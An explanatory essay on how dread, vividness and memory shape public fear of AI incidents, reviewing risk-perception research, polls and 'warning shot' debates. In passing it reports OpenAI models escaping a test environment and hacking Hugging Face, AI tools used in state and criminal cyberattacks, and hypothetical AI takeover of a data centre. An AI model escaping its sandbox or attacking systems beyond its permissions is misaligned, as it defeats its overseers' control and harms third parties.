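# Dread, vividness and public fear in responses to AI incidents

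## Why might the response to an AI incident depend on how frightening it is?

Risk perception is how dangerous people judge something to be, as distinct from the danger that experts measure or estimate. Psychologists ask people about hazards such as chemicals, sports, power stations and other technologies, and the answers often differ greatly from the death tolls. This matters for artificial intelligence because some people who work on AI safety expect governments to control the technology only after an event that alarms the public.

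Some AI security experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to put enough public pressure on policymakers, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), a July 2026 article in the business magazine Fortune. Three Mile Island is the Pennsylvania nuclear power station where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might escape their developers' control, but many people had dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist. Kahn and Forlini wrote just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and they asked whether this was the kind of incident those experts had expected.

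People who worry about stalled innovation draw the same comparison. A 2025 article on the law and policy site Just Security recalled how public backlash after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the nuclear industry, and warned that one large AI disaster could do the same to AI. Safety advocates hope for pressure on government instead, but both views assume that a bad enough event would stir the public.

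The expectation is that an event frightens the public and that this fear leads government to act. Each step can fail, and the terms for the event, the fear and the government's action are vague enough that a failure can go unnoticed.

### Incidents and warning shots

The most careful definitions of an AI incident come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They classify events by the harm they cause, not by how people feel about them. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The more severe categories are the "serious AI incident", which includes any death, and the "AI disaster", which disrupts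 a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

Perset and Aranda classify near misses separately, as "AI hazards", because nobody has yet come to harm. This distinction suits a regulator who records damage, but it is less useful for studying fear, since a near disaster can frighten people more than a small accident. The following sections therefore use "AI incident" more broadly, to mean an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. "Hazard" keeps its ordinary meaning of a source of possible harm.

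"Warning shot" is harder to define, because writers on AI safety use it for events of very different sizes. The *Warning shot* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that makes people more concerned about later ones and so lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). The break-in at Hugging Face is far from meeting that definition. The entry also notes that people use the term for any event that raises concern. *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry in an AI safety FAQ, traces the term in this field to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. Its example is an AI system that tries to take over a data centre and fails before it can do significant harm.

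The smaller sense of "warning shot" has prevailed in public debate. In this sense, a warning shot is an AI incident that is too small to be a catastrophe but could persuade people that one is possible. Peter Wallich, a policy expert who used to work for the British government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face hack was "a clear warning shot".

The "could" in that definition matters because people can react to a near miss in opposite ways. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, another piece on the EA Forum, describes one person who decides that it was close and that the danger deserves attention. Another notices that nothing bad happened, concludes that the danger is overblown, and takes more risks, in which case the near miss has failed as a warning. The essay's example is the Cold War, whose false alarms and near-launches some people cite as evidence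 that nuclear war was likely and others as evidence that the system worked.

### Fear, stated worry, salience and demand

The middle of the chain is the least clear part, because "public fear" can refer to four different things. Suppose a pollster calls a woman in September 2026 and asks how concerned she is that future AI could threaten human survival. She sincerely answers "very concerned" and agrees that AI companies should have to meet safety standards. But she had not thought about extinction before the call, does not worry about it afterwards, and in November votes based on the cost of living.

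Fear is an emotion that interrupts what a person is doing and pushes them to do something about the threat, and this woman feels none. Her answer to the pollster is stated worry, given in response to a question that somebody else chose to ask. Salience is how much an issue is on a person's mind compared with other issues, and AI has almost no salience for her. Her support for safety standards is policy demand, which takes her no effort to express on the telephone and which she may never mention to a politician.

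In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of American adults said they were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. A larger share, 86%, wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. At least 13% of respondents must therefore have backed the standards without being even somewhat concerned about human survival. People can want rules for AI because they distrust the companies, fear what other people will do with the technology, or simply think that rules are sensible, so a large majority for regulation is poor evidence that the public is frightened.

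People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as a top political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the online magazine ran between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, which is roughly nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

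That result doesn't show that voters don't care about AI. A voter who can name only two issues may choose rent and medical bills and still care about AI, and a question that allows more answers produces a higher figure. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an October survey by AP-NORC in which 35% of adults named AI among the issues most important to their vote. Alarming news over the summer and autumn may explain some of the gap between 6% and 35%, but nobody can say how much because the two surveys asked different questions of different groups. Even when people could name more issues, AI came far behind the economy, which 85% named.

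Low salience can also change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compared AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, polls showed that Americans opposed overturning it but gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans. On this view, an event can give worries that people already express much more political weight. This is only an analogy, and Jain added that anyone who claims to know the political effects of AI is lying.

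### Where the chain breaks

At the far end of the chain, people hope for a mobilization, meaning a rapid commitment of public money, law and new institutions to meet a threat. A congressional hearing is government action, but it falls short of a mobilization. The usual models are the American responses to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, and to the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the EA Forum, uses Sputnik to argue that institutions, like individuals, tend not to act until a single event forces them to.

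Widespread fear may not lead to a political response. Rothschild (2026) wrote in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, a mid-September article for the news site Axios, that fears over AI had "burst into the open" after new warnings of disaster. President Trump answered with online attacks on "doomers" and kept to a policy of building as fast as possible. The Democrats stressed the urgency of the issue but had no common plan, so frightened voters could not easily tell which party to reward. In the New York Times/Siena poll Rothschild reported on, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error.

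Even a very large harm does not guarantee a change in policy. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, lists past alarms about technology, including the hypothesis that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The pandemic killed millions of people, and some campaigners tried to ban gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new or stronger abilities. But AI Impacts found no significant change in policy by the end of 2023. The case is an imperfect test because it is still unsettled whether a laboratory was to blame, and people who disagree about the cause of a disaster are unlikely to unite behind a remedy. Disagreement about the cause of an AI disaster could also prevent people from agreeing on a response.

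Governments also act when the public is barely paying attention. Kahn and Forlini describe how Anthropic's Mythos model, unveiled in April 2026, alarmed national security officials and financial regulators with its ability to find weaknesses in software. In early June Trump signed an order to harden federal networks against AI-powered attacks and set up a classified process for testing the most advanced models. Days later the government briefly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. During the same weeks, The Argument found that 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. Alarmed officials had acted without pressure from a frightened public, though their measures were modest. The order invited companies to hand over models for testing and expressly ruled out any compulsory licence.

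The first link, from event to fear, fails less noticeably, because an event that frightens nobody soon drops out of the news. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter Digital Spirits, describes several such events from the months before the Hugging Face hack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages, but Congress held only one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing, and most people had forgotten the attack by the new year.

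A second case did more damage but drew less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and electoral authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. The essay suggests that incidents may get wide attention when someone with authority, such as the AI company itself, presents them as important, and that nobody did so in the Mexican case. This is a guess, unsupported by any count of news coverage or survey of opinion. Still, the contrast between the two cases is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public responds to the size of a harm.

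Events that harm almost nobody can still provoke a strong response. AI Impacts rates the harm from Three Mile Island as "too small to measure", yet for decades afterwards no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States. The accident does not fully explain this, because regulators were already tightening the rules and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, harmed no one and had little to do with genetically modified organisms, yet AI Impacts lists the 1997 news of her cloning among the events behind a sharp rise in European opposition to such organisms.

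A large harm can therefore frighten people less than a small one. Two properties from research on risk perception help to explain why. Dread is the feeling that a danger is uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and able to kill many people at once. Vividness is the degree to which information is concrete, emotionally interesting, easy to picture and close in time or place. An out-of-control reactor a few miles from people's homes is vivid and causes a good deal of dread. A tax record copied from a server in Mexico City causes very little dread and is hardly vivid, and copying a hundred million more adds almost nothing that a person could picture.

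## What makes a risk dreaded, and does AI qualify?

Researchers began to measure dread to help answer the policy question of how safe a technology has to be before the public will accept it. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed taking the answer from economic data. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at roughly the right balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so existing death rates would show what people would tolerate. He concluded that the public accepts risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives, if the benefit is the same.

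But a death rate cannot show whether people accept a risk or have no say in it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recall in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that doubts about Starr's assumptions led them and two colleagues to ask people directly. Their 1978 study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, started the psychometric paradigm, a survey method in which people rate hazards on many scales and researchers look for the few dimensions behind the ratings.

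### From nine scales to two factors

The 76 respondents in 1978 were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and some of their husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power, pesticides and handguns to bicycles and food colouring. Some respondents estimated how much each item benefited society, and others estimated the risk of dying from it. Those estimating risk ranked the items, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.

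Finally, respondents rated every item on nine seven-point scales covering qualities of the risk other than its size. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with almost the same wording. The table lists their nine scales and the factor, or underlying dimension, each belonged to in 1978. For control, the table instead uses the link with dread from later studies.

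| What people judged | Ends of the scale | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people take on the risk by choice | Voluntary to involuntary | Unknown |
| When death or injury follows | Immediate to delayed | Unknown |
| How well the people at risk understand it | Known precisely to not known | Unknown |
| How well science understands it | Known precisely to not known | Unknown |
| Whether the risk is new | New to old | Unknown |
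| Whether skill or care can prevent harm | Uncontrollable to controllable | Dread (later studies) |
| Whether it kills singly or in large numbers | Chronic to catastrophic | Dread |
| Whether people can think about it calmly | Common to dread | Dread |
| Whether a mishap would kill | Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | Dread |

The analysis begins by averaging over the respondents. Each hazard then has one mean rating on each scale, which makes a grid of 30 rows and nine columns. Many of the columns rise and fall together. Hazards that people call voluntary also tend to strike them as controllable and well known, as Slovic and colleagues point out, and hazards that seem to threaten future generations also seem catastrophic. Nine scales make 36 pairs, and factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could produce all 36 correlations at once. With two factors,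 and with every scale shifted so that its average is zero, the model is:

rating of hazard *i* on scale *j* ≈ *a*ⱼ × *D*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ × *U*ᵢ + error

*D* and *U* are the hazard's scores on the two factors. The loadings *a* and *b* measure how closely a scale follows each factor. A scale with a large *a* and a *b* near zero, such as the one for catastrophe, belongs almost entirely to *D*. The researchers chose the labels "dread" and "unknown" themselves, based on which scales had large loadings on each factor. They also kept the factors independent, so a hazard's score on one doesn't predict its score on the other.

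Hazards can be mapped by their scores for dread and for how unknown the risk is. The best-known map, in Slovic's 1987 Science article *Perception of Risk*, plots 81 hazards that people had rated on 18 characteristics. Nuclear power scores high on both dread and unknown. Cars are familiar and well understood, and arouse a moderate amount of dread. X-rays arouse little dread, but they fall towards the unknown side because their harm is invisible and delayed. X-rays and nuclear power can both harm people through radiation, so the physical cause of the harm cannot explain why they are so far apart on dread.

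Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted its risks reduced and the more they favoured strict regulation. Dread mattered more to these views than any other factor. Experts' judgements of risk, by contrast, stayed close to the number of deaths in an average year. Ordinary respondents could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but they did not equate risk with deaths per year. Correcting the public's estimates of deaths may therefore not change how risky people think a hazard is.

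In August 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and removed eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. The rest ranked the 30 risks in almost the same order as people had 35 years earlier. Nuclear power had an average risk score of 64, second only to handguns at 77. Motor vehicles scored 50, although they kill far more Americans than nuclear power does, and X-rays scored 20. The sample was small, but the agreement is stronger evidence because these people were very different from the members of an Oregon civic club in the 1970s.

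Dread now had more influence on perceived risk than in 1978, and it depended more on whether a risk was involuntary and uncontrollable. Studies from the mid-1980s had already included lack of control in dread, but the original analysis had grouped voluntariness with the "unknown" factor.

### Many deaths at one moment

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses "dread risk" more narrowly, for an unlikely event that kills many people at once, such as a plane crash that kills 200 people, as opposed to 200 separate car crashes. Researchers can apply this definition without a survey. It also leads to the testable prediction that people will avoid such a danger even when the alternative is more dangerous.

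After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a time, and some of them drove instead. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 more people than usual had died on the roads, more than died aboard the four hijacked planes. In a 2006 follow-up, he extended the comparison to the twelve months after the attacks and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths.

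The estimate depends on the baseline, since road deaths vary from year to year with factors such as weather and the economy. It also assumes that the extra deaths came from people who would otherwise have flown. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, from 2009, Jenny Su and colleagues argued for another explanation, that distress had made people drive worse. They found the rise in deaths in the Northeast, near the attacks, along with signs of more driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs.

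In 2012, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer responded by comparing regions in *9/11, Act II*. Road deaths had risen most where driving had risen most, which was where highways and cars were plentiful. Closeness to New York mattered less. This pattern fits the idea that people drove instead of flying better than the idea that stress alone caused the extra deaths. The exact toll is still uncertain. The role of dread is uncertain too, because new security queues and reduced flight schedules also gave people reasons to drive. But the episode is valuable evidence because it concerns what people did, whereas nearly everything else known about dread comes from questionnaires.

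Gigerenzer defines a dread risk by how many people it kills at once. Some risk analysts similarly proposed that the social cost of an accident grows as *N*ᵃ, where *N* is the number of deaths and *a* is greater than 1, so that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. Slovic and colleagues doubted that any formula based on deaths alone could work, and their main example was Three Mile Island. A count of deaths may capture part of what people dread, but it leaves out how well people think they understand the danger. The choice of definition matters for AI because a system that escaped its developers' control without killing anyone would not be a dread risk in Gigerenzer's sense, but could score high on several of the psychometric scales.

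### How much do the two factors explain?

The most persistent critic of the psychometric paradigm is Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, who objects mainly to its use of averaged ratings. One person's ratings contain a lot of noise and reflect personal habits, such as scoring everything high. Averaging over a whole sample cancels out most of this and leaves the differences between hazards. Dread can therefore predict average perceived risk very well, even though one person's dread of nuclear power is a poor guide to how risky that person thinks it is. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Sjöberg estimated that the standard factors explain only about a fifth of the variation between individuals.

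*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues, shows how large this effect can be for AI, although it used a different model. The researchers surveyed 500 people in each country. Respondents rated how much six occupations require each of eight traits, such as fairness and warmth, and how far AI could ever show those traits. For each occupation, the researchers counted the traits on which AI met the requirement and used the count to predict how afraid people were of AI in that role. The count explained 0.4% of the variation in fear among individuals. When the researchers averaged the same answers by country, it explained 40%.

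Another weakness is that respondents can rate a hazard only on the scales that a researcher thought to include. Slovic and colleagues acknowledged this and described an experiment in which the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, without giving them any scales. People put homicide close to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the standard scales are very different from theirs. Similarity may also determine how fear spreads. After someone poisoned Tylenol capsules in American shops in 1982, people became afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of foods, which would have been just as easy to poison. Sjöberg proposed a missing scale, whether a hazard seems to interfere with nature, and found that adding it improved the predictions.

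*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) contains the largest test of the scales. It introduced the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings for 1,004 sources of risk. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky the items were, and another of 2,360 rated them on nine scales much like those of 1978. The second group's ratings predicted 81.8% of the variation in average perceived risk, even for risks the researchers had not used to fit the model.

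Hussain and colleagues then tried to predict the same judgements without psychological scales. They used numerical data on which words people write near a term and which words come to mind when they hear it. A model that combined both sources explained 79.4% of the variation in the judgements, almost as much as the nine scales. Word associations and the nine scales together explained 91.0%. The scales had therefore captured most of what matters, but further analysis suggested that what they missed included raw emotion and how often people come across the word.

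The Basel data gave less support to the two-factor map. A single dimension, closely tied to dread and fatality, explained far more of the variation than any other. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Scales expected to measure "unknown", such as newness, were related to the main dimension at least as strongly as to the second. The dread factor seems robust, but the "unknown" factor may depend more on the particular 30 or 81 hazards that earlier researchers chose.

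Defenders of the paradigm can reply to the complaint about averages that the paradigm is meant to explain differences between hazards, such as why the public demands stricter rules for nuclear power than for cars, and that averages suit this purpose. Slovic and colleagues also never claimed that everyone thinks alike, and wrote that there is "no universal cognitive map". This reply is fair, but an average can still hide a politically important split. A country in which a third of people are terrified and the rest indifferent could have the same mean score as one in which everybody is slightly uneasy.

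Arguments about averaging don't settle whether dread makes a technology seem dangerous or whether people report dread because they already think the technology is dangerous. A survey that asks about dread and perceived danger at the same sitting cannot distinguish between these explanations. The ratings are a good guide to which hazards alarm people, but they are less useful for explaining why.

### Where AI falls on the map

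AI seems a strong candidate for dread. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) describe it as a typical example of a risk that is new and hard to control. Most people also have little choice about whether companies and governments use it on them. AI's place on the other dread scales is less clear. They cover whether a risk kills and whether it kills many people at once, and people asked to rate "AI" may have different uses of it in mind. Someone thinking of a biased hiring program would answer no to both, while someone thinking of autonomous weapons would answer yes.

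The Basel Risk Norms come closest to a direct measurement, since AI is one of the 1,004 items. However, Hussain and colleagues analyse the set as a whole and do not discuss where AI falls. They also finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT launched. The ratings therefore reflect the views of English speakers when few of them had knowingly used AI, which makes them a useful baseline but a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

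In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) avoided the vagueness of "AI" by asking about particular things it might do. They wrote 71 short statements about the next ten years, such as "AI raises living standards". Their 1,100 participants, who matched the German population on the main demographic measures, each rated 15 statements for how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it was positive or negative overall.

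The statements that people rated riskiest were that criminals misuse AI (+68.4 on a scale from −100 to +100), that AI supervises our private life (+67.1) and that AI determines warfare (+66.4). They rated AI being humorous the least risky (−22.5). Of the three riskiest, only warfare plainly involves killing on a large scale. Surveillance is involuntary and hard to escape, so people seem to consider control as well as death when they judge AI's risks. How likely a development seemed had no clear relation to how risky people thought it was.

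Across the 71 statements, perceived risk and perceived benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in the overall evaluation. Perceived benefit had a larger weight (+0.710) than perceived risk (−0.504), so people weigh benefits heavily when they judge AI. The 96.4% is so high partly because it comes from averages over many respondents, which raises the fit in the way that Sjöberg described, and partly because people who have just called something risky and useless are very likely to call it negative too. Brauner and colleagues did not measure dread, since they asked nothing about gut feeling or mass death. They asked about risk to the respondent and about harm to society, but left the second question out of the analysis because its answers followed the first so closely.

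The same group put the 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) report an average perceived risk of 19.3 for the experts and 34.7 for the public, on the same scale of −100 to +100. The experts also saw more benefit, averaging 15.3 against the public's −5.2. When the researchers analysed individuals instead of statements, benefit had about twice the weight of risk in the public's overall evaluations (0.703 against −0.361) and about three times the weight of risk in the experts' (0.623 against −0.195).

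This resembles the old gap between experts and the public over nuclear power, but expertise may not explain all of it. The experts' median age was 36.5 and the public's was 51, and older members of the public saw more risk than younger ones. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and through addresses in journals and conferences, so the experts may not represent their field. The experts' lower scores also do not prove that the public is wrong, because there is no agreed death toll for AI over the next ten years to check either group against.

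The public linked risk and benefit more closely than the experts did. People who saw AI as riskier also tended to see it as less useful, with a correlation of −0.639 among the public and −0.295 among experts. Many ordinary respondents may answer both questions from one general feeling about AI, while experts more often think that something can be both dangerous and useful. Brauner and colleagues found that the statements on which the public's expectations most exceeded the experts' included AI destroying humanity and AI escaping human control. The public thought both considerably more likely than the experts did, and both would score high on any dread scale.

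Dong and colleagues come closer to measuring an emotion, since they asked people to rate their fear of AI in each of the six occupations from 0 to 100. AI judges were the most feared or second most feared in all 20 countries, ahead of AI doctors in many of them, although a doctor's mistakes are more likely to kill. AI journalists were usually near the bottom. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. Their model, based on the traits AI seems to lack, consistently predicted too little fear of AI judges, and they concluded that some other factor contributed to it. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that a defendant cannot choose the judge or walk away from the verdict. That would fit the growing importance of control and choice in dread.

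Rafe and colleagues examined how concern is spread within the US population, which the German and country averages can't show. They took answers that the Pew Research Center collected from 5,255 adults in August 2024 and used latent class analysis to sort people into groups by their pattern of answers. The largest group, the "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8% of adults), mostly said they were "very concerned" about each risk. The "Extreme Alarm" group (29.1%) expressed still stronger concern. The "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) were somewhat concerned, and the "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%) had mixed views and were the most likely to be excited about the technology.

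The questions were about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal data, false information, loss of human connection and lost jobs, and none mentioned death or catastrophe. The people in the "Extreme Alarm" group were therefore strongly worried about harms that mostly affect one person at a time. Despite the group's label, such harms are close to the opposite of a dread risk in Gigerenzer's sense.

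Rafe and colleagues also found that people who were more concerned about AI were more likely to see speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as serious problems where they live. Some of the alarm about AI therefore comes from people who are alarmed about many things. This supports Sjöberg's point that a risk rating reflects the person as well as the hazard. It also means that the share of alarmed Americans could rise even if AI had done nothing to cause it.

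None of these studies measured dread of a specific AI event. They didn't ask people how catastrophic, uncontrollable and frightening it would be if, for example, an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory or shut down a hospital. Brauner and colleagues asked about specific developments, but only about their overall risk. Dong and colleagues asked about fear, but only of AI in everyday jobs. Hussain and colleagues used the full set of dread scales, but applied them to AI as a whole.

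The gap would be easy to fill, because researchers have already done the same for nuclear power. Slovic and colleagues report that splitting it into parts such as waste transport, uranium mining and reactor accidents left the two factors and their link with perceived risk almost unchanged. The scales should therefore work on AI events too. Those events could still score very differently on the two factors, and if Johnson and Tversky were right about similarity, people may judge an AI event by what it reminds them of. They might then fear an AI attack on a power grid as a cyberattack, and a drone that picks its own targets as a weapon, without either adding much to their dread of AI.

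## How do vivid images and remembered events change judgements of danger?

If people judge an AI event by what it reminds them of, their fear depends partly on what they happen to remember. Psychologists have described several ways people use memories, images and feelings as shortcuts for judging how likely or how bad a danger is. Only some of the classic experiments on these shortcuts held up when other researchers repeated them.

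### Ease of recall

A person who wonders how common divorce is may think of divorced friends instead of looking up the rate. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) called this the availability heuristic, which means judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads when examples are easy to recall for some other reason.

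In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, such as K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are much easier to recall by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another study, people listened to a list of 39 names, which had either 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, or 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who then said whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

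A simpler explanation for the second result is that people counted the names they could remember. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the ease of recall from the number of examples recalled by asking people to remember either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve recalled more examples but found the task harder, and they rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six.

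Tversky and Kahneman speculated that when an event has no past cases to count, people try to imagine a story leading to it, and think the event likely if a convincing story comes easily. They did not test this. The idea would apply to a catastrophe caused by AI, which people can only imagine.

In the best-known application to danger, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to compare the frequency of 41 causes of death. Students thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, but asthma killed about 20 times as many. Only 20% knew that strokes killed more people than all accidents combined. People generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also seemed to overestimate dramatic causes, such as floods and homicide, and underestimate less dramatic ones.

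News coverage may be one reason people misjudge how common different causes of death are. In 184 days of a local Oregon newspaper, Lichtenstein and colleagues counted 278 reported deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide was more common. The newspaper reported no deaths from diabetes. Warning new participants about the effects of publicity and memorable details did not make their answers more accurate.

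This is the study usually cited as evidence that sensational news distorts people's sense of what kills, but it never tested the difference between dramatic and quiet deaths statistically. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran that test on the study's data and on later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries. People overestimated them only in the 1978 American data, and the two later sets gave positive evidence that people's estimates were no more inflated for dramatic deaths than for quiet ones. The number of cases people knew of among their own family, friends and acquaintances was a better predictor of their estimates.

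People may therefore discount what they know only from the news. If so, heavy coverage of a rare AI accident might not convince the public that such accidents are common. The coverage could still frighten them because, as Pachur points out, people may judge how risky something feels in a different way from how they estimate how often it kills.

### Judging by feeling

Another shortcut, the affect heuristic, is to judge how dangerous something is by how one feels about it. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as the goodness or badness that a person senses in something, consciously or not. People can also use the same feeling to judge how useful something is, which would explain why they tend to see risky things as useless and useful things as safe. In reality, risk and benefit are more likely to go together, since people rarely tolerate a technology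 that is both dangerous and useless.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this in two ways. They first asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as pesticides and cars. Half the students had as long as they liked, and half had about five seconds per rating. If people rely more on feeling when they have little time to reason, their ratings of risk and benefit should be more negatively correlated under time pressure. The average correlation across the items was −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it.

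In the second experiment, 213 American students read short texts that described only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. After they read a text that called nuclear power safe, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits. Both texts about nuclear risk mentioned Three Mile Island. One cited the accident as proof of danger, and the other said that even the worst nuclear accident in American history had harmed nobody's health.

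Only half of the attempts to change a rating of risk or benefit succeeded. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time, and moved the opposite way in the remaining cases. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people and confirmed the main result, except that learning of low benefits did not raise perceived risk. They cautioned that neither study shows that feeling is the cause. A reader might instead reason that a safe technology is probably well made and therefore useful.

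This pattern, whatever its mechanism, fits the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit that Brauner and colleagues found in the German public's views of AI. An alarming incident could make AI seem less useful as well as more dangerous. Conversely, people who find a chatbot helpful may take warnings about AI less seriously.

### Ignoring the odds

Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and largely ignore how unlikely it is. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) used this argument to explain why people often worry more about terrorism than about statistically larger everyday risks.

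Much of the evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). In one experiment, described in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, people said how much they would pay to avoid the chance of an electric shock. The median offer was $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. If someone who offered $10 to avoid a 99% chance weighed the harm by its probability, they would offer about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead of a shock, people offered 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

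Rottenstreich and Hsee thought the same applied to pleasant outcomes. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was chosen by 35% of people when the prize was certain and by 70% when they had only a 1% chance of getting the prize they chose, as if low odds mattered less for a kiss than for money. Klein and colleagues (2018) gave 7,218 people the same choice in *Many Labs 2*, a large-scale project that repeated many psychology experiments. They found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely.

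The failed replication does not refute the shock result, since hope and fear may work differently. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011) reports that people demanded the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless shock as to accept a certain one. Emotion may not be the reason. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that money is easier to combine with a percentage. People can work out 1% of $20, but it is hard to work out 1% of a shock when they don't know what the shock is worth in money.

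A vivid image can raise the amount people will pay for insurance. In a 1993 study, Eric Johnson and three colleagues asked people what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. One group offered an average of $14.12 for a policy covering death from any act of terrorism. Another group offered an average of $12.03 for a policy covering death for any reason, even though that policy is worth at least as much, since it covers terrorism as well as causes such as mechanical failure and pilot error.

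A third group offered $10.31 for cover against mechanical failures unrelated to terrorism. The two policies that covered only some causes of death were therefore valued at $24.43 together, about twice as much as the policy that covered everything. This is probably because "terrorism" and "mechanical failure" each bring a scene to mind, whereas "any reason" does not. Each group saw only one policy, so no one contradicted themselves, and most people would probably notice the inconsistency if they saw all three. But people often hear about dangers one at a time, and a specific threat can then seem worse than the whole category it belongs to.

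### When large numbers leave people unmoved

People can be just as insensitive to the number of victims. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes valuing something by calculation from valuing it by feeling. People who calculate give more weight to four pandas than to one, while people who go by feeling respond to the thought of an endangered panda, and three more pandas change that feeling very little.

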